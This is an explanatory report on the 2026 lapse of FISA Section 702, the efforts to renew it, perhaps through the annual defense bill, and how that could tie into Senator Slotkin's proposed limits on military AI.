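*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were close to a three-year extension of Section 702 with modest reforms when President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting director of national intelligence. Democrats objected that Pulte had no intelligence experience and might use the data against Trump's opponents. Both chambers then rejected short extensions, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Trump also said he would not sign a renewal unless Congress attached a voter ID bill.

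The lapse put less pressure on Congress than it might have. Agencies can continue collecting under existing court orders until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that senior intelligence and law enforcement officials asked Congress in November to restore the authority.

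Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January, which improves the prospects for reform. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports that Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports Section 702 and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew it before January. Himes thinks the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden, who wants stronger privacy rules, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

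Supporters of a quick renewal may attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. As of November 18, they had not decided whether to do so, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. If they succeed, the Government Surveillance Reform Act will lose its best chance of passing, and its ban on buying data will have to pass some other way.

The defense bill is also the most likely route for limits on military AI. Slotkin told NOTUS in June that she expected her proposal to be in the Senate's base text, which she took as a sign of support from both parties. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. That month, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center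 for American Progress, 2026) was still urging Congress to include strong limits. If the final bill contained both Slotkin's limits and an unreformed Section 702, lawmakers who care about privacy would have to accept or reject them together.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The coming deadline for Section 702 will give reformers another chance to bargain, but they would have to rewrite their own exceptions if they wanted any new limits to cover public posts.
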